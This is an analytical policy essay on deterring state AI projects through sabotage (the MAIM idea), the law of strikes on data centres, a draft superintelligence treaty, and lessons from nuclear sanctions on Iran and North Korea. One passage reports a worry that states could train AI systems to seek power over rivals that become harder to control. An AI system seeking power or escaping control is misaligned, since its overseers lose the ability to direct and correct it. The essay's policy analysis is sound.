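A simple model shows how reliable sabotage would need to be. Suppose that dominance is worth 1,000 to a state, that its project costs 50, and that sabotage defeats the project with probability *s*. The state goes ahead if

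(1 − *s*) × 1,000 > 50.

To deter a state with so much to gain, sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time. If the rival could also credibly threaten wider damage worth 450, a success rate above 50 per cent would be enough. Abecassis therefore expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment. If sabotage is unreliable, the rival can deter such a state only by threatening other things the state values, which makes war more likely.

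Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. Limited sabotage would show a rival that others were prepared to go further. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and if it fortified its project anyway, other states would know its intentions.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two philosophers who oppose a race for human-level AI, agree that deterrence could delay progress. They don't expect it to stop progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They still favour studying deterrence further, since a delay could give researchers time to make AI safer. But they warn that states in a long standoff might train AI systems to seek power over rival states, and that such systems could be harder to control.

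On this defence, MAIM would only delay AI projects. That is more plausible than the original claim, but a state that expected only a delay would have less reason to give up its project.

### The risk of war

A country that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred from carrying it out. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document stating that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this could ignore China's threat of sabotage.

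The United States could also refuse to leave its projects vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it fortifies them and promises massive retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends the milder policy of committing to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals or sabotages US AI systems. If these responses were severe enough, they would deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

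Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI projects will become so well defended against hackers and insiders that missiles are the only remaining threat. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

The RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this description mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They also argue that rational states would escalate anyway if they didn't cooperate, and that an agreed escalation ladder would make each step less likely to be misread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives some support to the point about races, warning that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

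Threats of sabotage would not necessarily make war less likely. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and in one where the American government races for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether deterrence or a race is more likely to lead to nuclear escalation. Their answer seems the best available, because every estimate here rests on reasoning about events that haven't happened.

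### When a company owns the data centre

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory about states, but private companies build most of the leading AI models, and many of their data centres serve civilians as well as armed forces. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also hit, perhaps not deliberately. According to Georgia Tech, no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before.

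Iran's strikes on commercial data centres followed an American and Israeli attack on the country in February. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said the sites supported "the enemy’s military and intelligence activities". The damage interrupted services that banks relied on. The strikes show that a state can hit a commercial data centre and may be willing to harm its civilian customers. But Iran was fighting a war, and its stated aim was not to stop an AI project, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether threatening a data centre would deter an AI project.

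Building a data centre far from a city would protect the city's residents from an explosion, but an attack could still destroy records that a bank in the city kept on the servers. Attacking a site used only to train new models would do less harm, provided that the attacker could distinguish it from sites that businesses rely on.

Private ownership also makes it harder to attribute responsibility. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. This is right about denial, but a company that mistakes covert sabotage for a technical fault won't receive the warning that the escalation ladder is meant to send. The attacker also has to decide whether a company's project is really its government's. Threatening a government may achieve little if it didn't order the project and doesn't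 know how far the work has got.

### Whether an attack would be legal

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but this is hard to extend to a model that might give its owner dominance in a year or two. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could treat a bid for dominance as an act of war. They expect norms to shift as governments understand the danger, but that prediction doesn't make an attack lawful now.

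Once an armed conflict has begun, the parties may attack only military objectives, and the harm they expect to cause civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that if a facility makes an effective contribution to military action, the whole building can count as a military objective under the dominant legal view. He added that an army may raise legal concerns by putting its AI systems on servers that civilians also use, since this could make a strike more likely.

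SMEX, a digital rights group, says data centres should not be lawful targets at all. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the questions of whether stored data can be a target and whether staff could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

The law on cyber sabotage is less settled. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) examines the consequences of states interpreting "attack" and "data" differently. A state that ruined an AI model without damaging any hardware might deny that this was an attack.

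These rules fit MAIM badly. A company's training site might not qualify as a military objective if no army used it. Even if it did, the attacker would have to weigh the speculative benefit of preventing a future danger against immediate harm to people who depended on the site.

### A treaty that would authorise attacks

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that would permit attacks to disable AI projects under stated conditions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit.

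The treaty would also require members to put any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. It is not aimed at ordinary military AI. For example, the PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in 2025 could have used them without inspectors.

Article XII of the draft treaty covers "Protective Actions". A member could act if it had credible evidence that any state or organisation, inside or outside the treaty, was breaking the rules to build superintelligence, or was about to. The member could use cyber operations, seize chips or destroy equipment by military force. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

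The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member could not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

These limits have gaps. Members would have to minimise harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would review each action, but members would not need its approval beforehand. An urgent inspection would need the consent of the whole Council. China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centre, but the United States could still decide alone that it had enough evidence to attack.

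Scher and colleagues base Article XII of their draft treaty on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and argue that the danger may develop so quickly that countries have to act first. This is their own reading of the Charter. Members of the treaty could agree not to object to attacks on one another, but they couldn't waive the rights of a country that had refused to join. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

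### Why the threat may stop working

A government can disable an AI project only while the project needs something that the government can find and reach. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, but chips may spread to places that nobody monitors, and developers may learn to train large models across many small sites.

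Barnett also cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations today, the requirement would fall below the draft treaty's upper limit in about two years at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one. Control would be harder still once a developer had released such a model, because a handful of chips could run it, even though training it might take 10,000 to 100,000.

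Barnett thinks governments can reverse a lack of deterrence and enforcement by deciding to do more, but that it would be almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms or recall a dangerous model. Because the point of no return may go unrecognised, he wants governments to prepare early. Researchers have very roughly measured the fall in training costs, but claims about the point of no return and the arrival of catastrophically dangerous models rest on reasoning.

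His argument is a good reason to set up monitoring while large data centres are still necessary. It also makes MAIM look less stable, because a government that thinks it is losing the ability to stop its rival has more reason to attack early, on evidence that may turn out to be wrong.

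## How the nuclear case differs

The UN Security Council began listing the organisations behind Iran's nuclear programme almost two decades before Israel and the United States first bombed Iranian nuclear plants to keep the country from building a weapon. Nobody is known to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI project. Supporters of sanctions or threats against AI developers often cite the measures against Iran, but the results were mixed even for nuclear weapons, and a nuclear programme has weaknesses that an AI laboratory lacks.

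### The Iranian organisations the UN named

The Council's dispute with Iran was about enrichment, which raises the share of one type of uranium, uranium-235. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a nuclear weapon usually about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. In July 2006 the Council told Iran to stop enriching. Iran carried on, and on 23 December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, whose annex named organisations and people.

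The annex included the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran, a state agency, and 7th of Tir, part of the state arms industry. According to a list published by the Council of the European Union (2007), 7th of Tir was listed for its role in the centrifuge programme. The same list names the company that controlled 7th of Tir and identifies that company's owner as the Defence Industries Organisation, which was already under UN sanctions.

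The UN's 2006 sanctions on Iran combined a list of named organisations with controls on goods, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006). Each UN member had to freeze any assets that the named organisations, or companies they owned or controlled, held on its territory. It also had to stop its own people from supplying anyone in Iran with goods that could help with enrichment, heavy-water reactors or missiles, even if the goods came from a third country. Before it allowed certain sensitive exports for a permitted purpose, it had to secure the right to check where and how Iran used them.

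The Council stated two aims, to "persuade" Iran to comply and to "constrain" its nuclear and missile technology. Unlike the American notice that listed BAAI, the resolution also set terms for relief. If inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching uranium, the Council would suspend the sanctions for as long as the halt lasted. The resolution addressed these terms to the government, which made sense because the government ran the programme and a centrifuge company could not have met them alone.

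The Council tightened the sanctions several times. Resolution 1747 of March 2007 banned Iranian arms exports and added more names, including the state-owned Bank Sepah. Kimmitt (2007), in *Statement by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Robert M. Kimmitt*, accused the bank of financing missile development. Resolution 1929 of June 2010 barred Iran from buying stakes in uranium mines or sensitive nuclear businesses abroad, according to a summary by the Hong Kong Legislative Council.

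The UN Security Council's committee published a reason with many of the names, though often with little detail. In its 2012 list, the Council described Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as a senior defence scientist whom the IAEA had asked to interview about a physics research centre he used to run, and noted that Iran had refused.

### What the sanctions achieved

In 2010 the Council set up a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. The panel concluded the next year that the sanctions were slowing Iran's nuclear and missile procurement, but that Iran was still evading them through front companies, which hide the real buyer. A buyer who can't order openly from a manufacturer has to pay a middleman for the risk, and may get worse goods or none at all.

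Iran's programme still grew, from a few hundred centrifuges when the Council adopted resolution 1737 to about 19,000 by 2013. It might have had more without sanctions, but nobody can say how many, because Iranian engineers also had technical trouble and the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around 2010.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries to keep enrichment below 4 per cent for fifteen years, give up most of its enriched uranium and accept closer inspection. In return, the Council lifted its sanctions. The lists of names probably did less to bring about the deal than the oil and banking sanctions that the United States and the European Union added from 2012, which cut Iran's oil exports by about half. The United States also stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether, which the Council had originally demanded and never got.

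The Iranian case is therefore fairly good evidence that sanctions can constrain a programme, but weak evidence that naming organisations changes a government's mind. A US listing of a Chinese laboratory names an organisation, as the UN annex did, but has no oil embargo to back it.

### Renewed sanctions and war

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, according to the UK government (2025). The notification started a 30-day process known as snapback, which the negotiators of 2015 had designed to get around the veto. UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which failed by four votes to nine with two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security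 Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025).

The old resolutions came back into effect on the evening of 27 September, New York time, and governments then had to turn them into national law. *S.R.O. No. 1892(I)/2025* (2025), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, did so two days later for 43 people and 78 organisations. Britain reimposed sanctions on the same number of names, 121, and had just announced more than 70 of its own.

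China, Russia and Iran say these sanctions don't exist, arguing that the 2015 arrangements expired in October 2025, according to Security Council Report (2026), a non-profit that follows the Council's work. The committee that oversees the sanctions takes some decisions by consensus, so the dispute has severely hampered it. It had no chair and no panel of experts in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing on who should lead its other committees that year. The Council's elected members called this the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

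Israel and the United States attacked Iran before the sanctions returned. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel and the United States started a second war on 28 February 2026. Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reports that a ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but that the United States then resumed its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking its promises about the Strait of Hormuz. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that under the memorandum Iran would at least have diluted its enriched uranium, and the United States would have waived sanctions without permanently ending them.

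The strikes did heavy damage. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the sites. American officials disagreed about how much damage the first round did. President Trump said it had "obliterated" the facilities, but a preliminary intelligence report found them badly damaged but not destroyed. The director of the CIA later said that Iran had lost its only plant for turning uranium into metal, a loss that would take years to overcome. AP's *Iran isn't actively enriching uranium but movement detected near nuclear sites* (2025) reports all three assessments.

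The strikes also led Iran to shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the first attack, Iran had declared 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran could make about ten if it enriched this stock further (440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6). Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). They haven't seen Iran's stock since June 2025. The IAEA estimated in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms was at Isfahan and some was at Natanz, but it can't rule out that Iran has moved some of the material.

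In early December 2026 the war was at a stalemate, with the American navy blockading Iranian ports and Iran keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed. CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* reports that Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement. A few days later he said it would "make sense" for Israel to strike again, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

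Bombing has so far done more visible damage to Iran's enrichment plants than sanctions did. But the uranium is still unaccounted for, Iranian engineers still have their expertise, and the war that began in February has killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. The bombing may also have made Iran's leaders more eager to have a nuclear weapon, though outsiders can't tell.

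### North Korea and the Khan network

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. The Council's sanctions committee didn't add any organisations to its sanctions list until April 2009. The list has since grown to about 75 organisations and 80 people, and the Council has restricted most of the country's trade. North Korea had tested five more devices by 2017 and now has perhaps several dozen weapons.

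By the time of the first listing, North Korea already had its own uranium deposits and a reactor that made plutonium, another bomb material. Its nuclear organisations had no civilian customers abroad to lose, and its government was willing to let the population endure the hardship sanctions caused. China, its main trading partner, enforced the sanctions unevenly. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had reported on violations.

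Sanctions listing worked poorly in the nuclear case partly because it came late. It also comes late for China's AI laboratories, though many of them have foreign customers and so have more to lose than a North Korean weapons institute.

The second case is A. Q. Khan's supply network, which governments broke up. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home. After helping Pakistan build its bomb, he and his partners sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, traders in Dubai handled shipments, and engineers in Europe supplied expertise.

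American and British intelligence services got inside the network. In October 2003 they had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Other countries prosecuted several of his partners.

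Public listing had almost nothing to do with the breakup of A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. The United States sanctioned 13 people and three companies from the network in January 2009, almost five years after Khan's confession. Officials succeeded because they identified the members in secret and then seized goods and arrested people. A public listing during the investigation would have warned its members.

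Khan's partners were also hard to replace, because few people could make centrifuge parts and fewer would sell them to Libya. Ordinary distributors can resell graphics processors, so arresting a few distributors would help only if they were the ones with access to large shipments.

### Uranium and chips

The usual argument for applying nuclear methods to AI starts with chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them compare chips with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A large model needs advanced chips just as a bomb needs fissile material. Both are physical, so a government can stop them at a border, which it can't do with an algorithm.

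Chips may in some respects be a better choke point than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, and Iran and North Korea both built enrichment plants despite sanctions. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on a few makers of chip-making machines. Chips also become outdated, so a laboratory that smuggles in a batch needs newer ones within several years to keep up and has to evade the controls repeatedly. A country that acquires enough uranium-235 for a bomb can keep it indefinitely, because it takes hundreds of millions of years to decay.

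Highly enriched uranium has no legitimate mass market, so an unexplained kilogram is a scandal. But companies sell advanced chips by the million to hospitals, banks and film studios. Chips are also harder to detect because they give off no radiation, as Sastry and colleagues point out in one of the works Hatz reviews.

The number of chips a military AI project needs is also far less certain than the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Twenty-five kilograms of highly enriched uranium is a rough figure, since a skilled designer could use less, but it gives inspectors a quantity to guard. No such figure exists for military AI, where one project may need sixteen chips and another a hundred thousand. A control that catches the larger purchase will probably miss the smaller one. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a given task requires, while the amount of uranium needed for a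 bomb has changed much more slowly.

### The organisations and their work

The UN list that Pakistan put into law in 2025 has 78 organisations for Iran's nuclear and missile work combined, while the PLA buys AI from well over a thousand suppliers. Iran's main nuclear organisations belonged to the state and ran a handful of large plants. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are leading the development of AI and may give less weight to the national interest.

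This difference makes AI suppliers harder to list but easier to deter, since those that export have more to lose than a state atomic agency. These exporters are the organisations a listing is most likely to influence, but the nuclear precedent includes few of them, so it provides little evidence about them.

Civilian and military nuclear work overlap too. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel for years and then bomb material in weeks. But the level of enrichment separates the two fairly well. In June 2026 the IAEA described Iran as the only non-nuclear-armed member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to The National's *UN says IAEA lost oversight of Iran's nuclear programme after US-Israeli strikes* (2026). Iran denied wanting a bomb, and the percentage doesn't prove otherwise, but it was a reason for suspicion that inspectors could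 measure.

No single measurement separates a civilian model from a military one. The number of operations used in training partly indicates how capable a model is, but not what it is for.

### Tests, copies and inspectors

Seismographs around the world recorded North Korea's first test within minutes, so nobody could seriously dispute that it had a device. A new AI ability produces no such signal. A developer may announce it, an army may reveal it in combat, or it may stay secret. A nuclear test isn't a reliable threshold either, since South Africa built six bombs without a full test, and Iran's enemies were alarmed enough to start two wars even though it hadn't built a bomb. Even so, the nuclear steps before a test, such as enriching uranium to 60 per cent, are easier to define than the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

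The nuclear case also differs in timing. The Council took three and a half years to get from its first sanctions on Iran to resolution 1929, and Iran's programme was still years from a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz think the speed of AI makes negotiations much harder, because the technology may have changed before diplomats finish.

Once someone has trained a model, anyone with the files can copy it perfectly. Hatz reports that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. The closest is the copying of a weapon design. Investigators found electronic designs on computers belonging to members of the Khan network, and could never be sure they had found every copy. But a government with a weapon design still needs the uranium, whereas one with a model's parameters has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

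This difference is smaller for military systems than for general models. An army that downloads a language model still lacks targeting data, sensors, secure networks and trained operators. A drone maker may also keep its navigation software private. Sanctions can still restrict access to all of these, even though they can't restrict access to the language model.

Nuclear material leaves physical evidence that is hard to remove. In 2003 Iran delayed the IAEA's access to Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that it had passed off as a watch factory, and renovated the building. Inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium there. For an American–Soviet missile treaty, experts measured the neutrons from warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz, who describe this test, say that AI has no comparable one, because researchers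 don't understand neural networks well enough to produce evidence that other experts would accept.

Baker, another researcher whose work Hatz reviews, is more hopeful. He argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre if the owner let them in. They would then know how much computing power a laboratory had, but not whether the laboratory was working for an army.

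The Iranian case also shows how much inspection depends on consent. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were legally untenable because of threats and attacks. The agency has decades of experience, a treaty behind it and working instruments, but it still can't find out where the uranium is. An AI inspectorate would start without the experience, the treaty or the instruments.

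### Law, votes and retaliation

When Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check its nuclear material. Almost every country has joined, and the treaty offers members access to civilian nuclear technology in return. The UN Security Council could therefore present its sanctions as enforcing Iran's own commitments. Iran objected that it was exercising its right to peaceful technology, and complained that nobody sanctioned Israel, which never joined.

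No treaty forbids China, or anyone else, from building military AI. The United States builds it too and encourages its companies to help. When the Commerce Department lists a Chinese laboratory for advancing China's military modernisation, it is penalising work that is lawful in China and that American laboratories do for the Pentagon. The listing is still lawful, because a country may choose what it exports, but these facts make it harder to persuade other governments to join in.

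The UN's authority brought wider compliance in Iran's case. Pakistan put the UN's sanctions list into law in 2025, although it has since abstained in a vote on whether the Security Council should discuss Iran. The United States can't require Pakistan to enforce the Entity List, which covers only goods subject to American export rules.

The UN Security Council will not list a Chinese AI laboratory, because China can veto the resolution. The Council's authority over Iran also depended on agreement between the permanent members. China and Russia voted for resolution 1737 in 2006 but now say that its sanctions have lapsed. A UN list is strong against a country without powerful allies, but much less useful in a contest between great powers, where most military AI is developed.

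Iran could do little about its listing in 2006. It did not close the Strait of Hormuz until 2026, in response to war. China can retaliate against sanctions by restricting rare earths, and it used that power to get the affiliates rule suspended. North Korea was harder to coerce than Iran, partly because it had a bomb and China's protection, and China is much stronger than either.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Military AI | Effect on sanctions against AI developers |
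|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material; little legitimate trade in bomb-grade material | Advanced chips; few makers, millions of lawful buyers | Useful against large models, weak against small systems |
| Organisations | Mostly state bodies; 78 on the UN's Iran list | Well over a thousand PLA suppliers, many private | More to find, but some easier to deter |
| Civilian and military work | Same machines, but enrichment level can be measured | Same model can do both; no agreed measurement | Officials must rely on contracts and contacts |
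| Visible threshold | A test, or enrichment above civilian levels | None that everyone would recognise | Hard to say when to act |
| Copying | Designs copy easily, material doesn't | Trained models copy perfectly | A listing can't recall a published model |
| Inspection | Established methods, which need consent | No inspectorate; chips countable, purposes not | Conditions for removal are harder to check |
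| Treaty and norms | Near-universal treaty against spread | No treaty against development | Fewer governments have a reason to help |
| Authority | UN lists that bind every member, if permanent members agree | Unilateral lists; China can veto a UN one | Foreign compliance depends on American leverage |
| Retaliation | Iran weak when first listed | China controls minerals that the United States needs | Washington may hold back |

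### What carries over

The methods of evasion are much the same in both cases. Iran bought dual-use goods through front companies and middlemen, as Chinese military buyers do now. Investigators who spent years on nuclear networks know to look for shared addresses, new companies with one customer, and orders that don't fit the buyer's business. The Khan case also gives a reason to keep some findings secret until officials can seize a shipment or arrest the key people.

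Resolution 1737 contained some provisions that an AI listing could borrow. It covered companies that a listed organisation controlled, even without a majority stake. It also let a state block any unlisted item that it judged would help enrichment, so officials didn't have to predict every component. Its right to check where a buyer used a sensitive item would suit servers with advanced chips. However, a Chinese buyer would be unlikely to grant that right, and chips are easy to move after an inspection.

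Sanctions on organisations that build military AI could copy the Council's terms for relief, but applying them would be harder. An inspector can confirm that a centrifuge has stopped but would struggle to confirm that a software company has dropped a military customer.

Chip controls are the most promising measure to carry over from the nuclear case, if the aim is only to slow the training of large models. The nuclear history supports that modest aim, since sanctions slowed Iran's procurement even though its nuclear programme grew.

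### How useful is the analogy?

Hatz finds that critics usually reject the analogy between AI and nuclear technology because the two differ too much. They point out that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that people still disagree about its dangers. She accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful for three purposes that don't require close similarity.

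Concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence and stability, help people describe a rivalry precisely. The history also contains mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, Boudreaux and colleagues think, it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to distrust any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead, and Beijing sees the chip controls in roughly those terms. The early proposals for international control also make bold ideas about AI seem less outlandish.

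This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history but a weaker one of copying nuclear policy, and Hatz doesn't claim otherwise. Her selection of works also somewhat favoured the analogy, because she left out those that didn't draw recommendations for AI from a nuclear case and those that wanted existing agreements to cover particular AI weapons. The second group might have been the most relevant to military AI. None of her four categories is about sanctions on named organisations.

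The historical evidence is thin. In their study of the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe note that there was only one early nuclear age to learn from. Iran, North Korea and the Khan network add some variety, but they are only three cases, and each involved diplomacy, sabotage or luck as well as sanctions. They are more useful for ruling out strong claims, such as that enough sanctions listings will stop a determined state, than for predicting how a particular listing will affect an AI company.

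The nuclear analogy is most useful for raising questions that can then be answered about AI itself. Looking for an equivalent of uranium leads to evidence about chip supply, and looking for an equivalent of the IAEA shows that none exists. The analogy becomes misleading when people also take the answers from the nuclear case, for example by assuming that other governments will cooperate because they cooperated over Iran.

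### Preventing a weapon and deterring its use

Writers on AI often merge nuclear non-proliferation and nuclear deterrence when they draw comparisons. Non-proliferation uses export controls, inspections and sanctions to restrict who acquires the weapon. Deterrence accepts that a rival has the weapon and threatens to retaliate if the rival uses it. Putting an AI developer on a sanctions list is a non-proliferation policy.

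Success in deterring the use of nuclear weapons is no evidence that deterrence can stop countries from acquiring them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many people credit deterrence for this, though it is hard to prove. In the same period India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have done so. Threats of retaliation didn't stop them and may have encouraged them, because a country that fears attack has reason to want a deterrent of its own. In the earlier formula, a threat can raise *B*, the value of the military work, as well as its cost. China might likewise respond to sanctions on its military AI by deciding that it needs more of it.

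Nuclear deterrence also took a long time to become stable. In Fujimoto and Benz's account, the United States first relied on having more and better weapons than the Soviet Union. As the gap closed, each side came to depend on forces that could survive a first strike, and eventually neither could win a nuclear war. They then negotiated treaties to limit the weapons that made a crisis most dangerous. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' main arsenals, expired in February 2026. Boudreaux and colleagues think that even the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that an AI agreement will have to wait for a similar understanding.

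A government could try to deter particular uses of military AI without restricting who builds it. It could plausibly threaten war only over a grave use, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Such an agreement doesn't require anyone to count chips or identify suppliers. But each side would struggle to tell whether the other had broken it, and it wouldn't slow the development of other military AI.

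MAIM takes its name from nuclear deterrence, but it threatens a project before anyone has used the result. The attacks on Iran's nuclear plants are therefore a closer precedent than the Cold War standoff. Israel and the United States knew which plants to bomb, but afterwards inspectors could no longer find out where the uranium was. A government that sabotaged an AI laboratory would likewise have to worry about copies of the model, without knowing how many to look for.
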